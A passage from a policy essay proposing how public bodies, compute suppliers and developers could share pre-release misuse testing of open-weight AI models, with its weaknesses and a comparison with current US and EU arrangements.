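Suppliers, developers and governments could each do the part that suits them. For a new open-weight model, a mixed arrangement might work like this:

1. A public body publishes a threshold, such as completing a simulated attack on a defended network, and says what happens to a model that crosses it.
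2. Compute suppliers provide testing tools and cheap computing power, so that small developers can afford the tests.
3. The developer retrains a copy of the model as an attacker would, runs the tests on that copy and reports the results before publishing any weights.
4. The public body repeats some of the tests and can attack the model in ways the developer didn't try.
5. A model below the threshold goes out as planned. For a model above it, the developer keeps the weights private or gives them only to vetted defenders.

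The supplier would never decide which models were safe enough to sell chips for, and a closed developer couldn't set a limit that blocked its competitors. OpenAI has shown with gpt-oss that the third step is possible. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing would fit this design if a public body set the threshold.

This approach has several problems. A developer that wants to publish its model might test it for misuse only half-heartedly, so the public body needs to run its own attacks. NVIDIA's tools might work best on its own chips, so the tests should run on any company's chips. A threshold could also be out of date within months. The hardest problem is that a developer in a country that ignored the threshold could publish anyway. A threshold in the United States and Europe would still slow the spread of dangerous abilities if American and European developers were ahead, but much less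 if the best open-weight models kept coming from China.

No complete arrangement of this kind exists. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their most advanced models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Google and Microsoft are also large compute suppliers. The agreements provide for government tests but set no public limit that would stop a release.

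The EU comes closer to a government-led standard, although developers still propose the risk threshold. Under its voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the developer of a systemic-risk model justifies the level of risk it considers acceptable and tests the model against it. The Commission's AI Office supervises this process, in which compute suppliers have no formal role.

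Some of the practical cooperation is already routine. For example, CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on NVIDIA chips, using software that AISI built and hacking tasks that university researchers helped develop. But no public body has taken the first step, which is to say in advance how dangerous an open-weight model must be before its developer is barred from publishing it.
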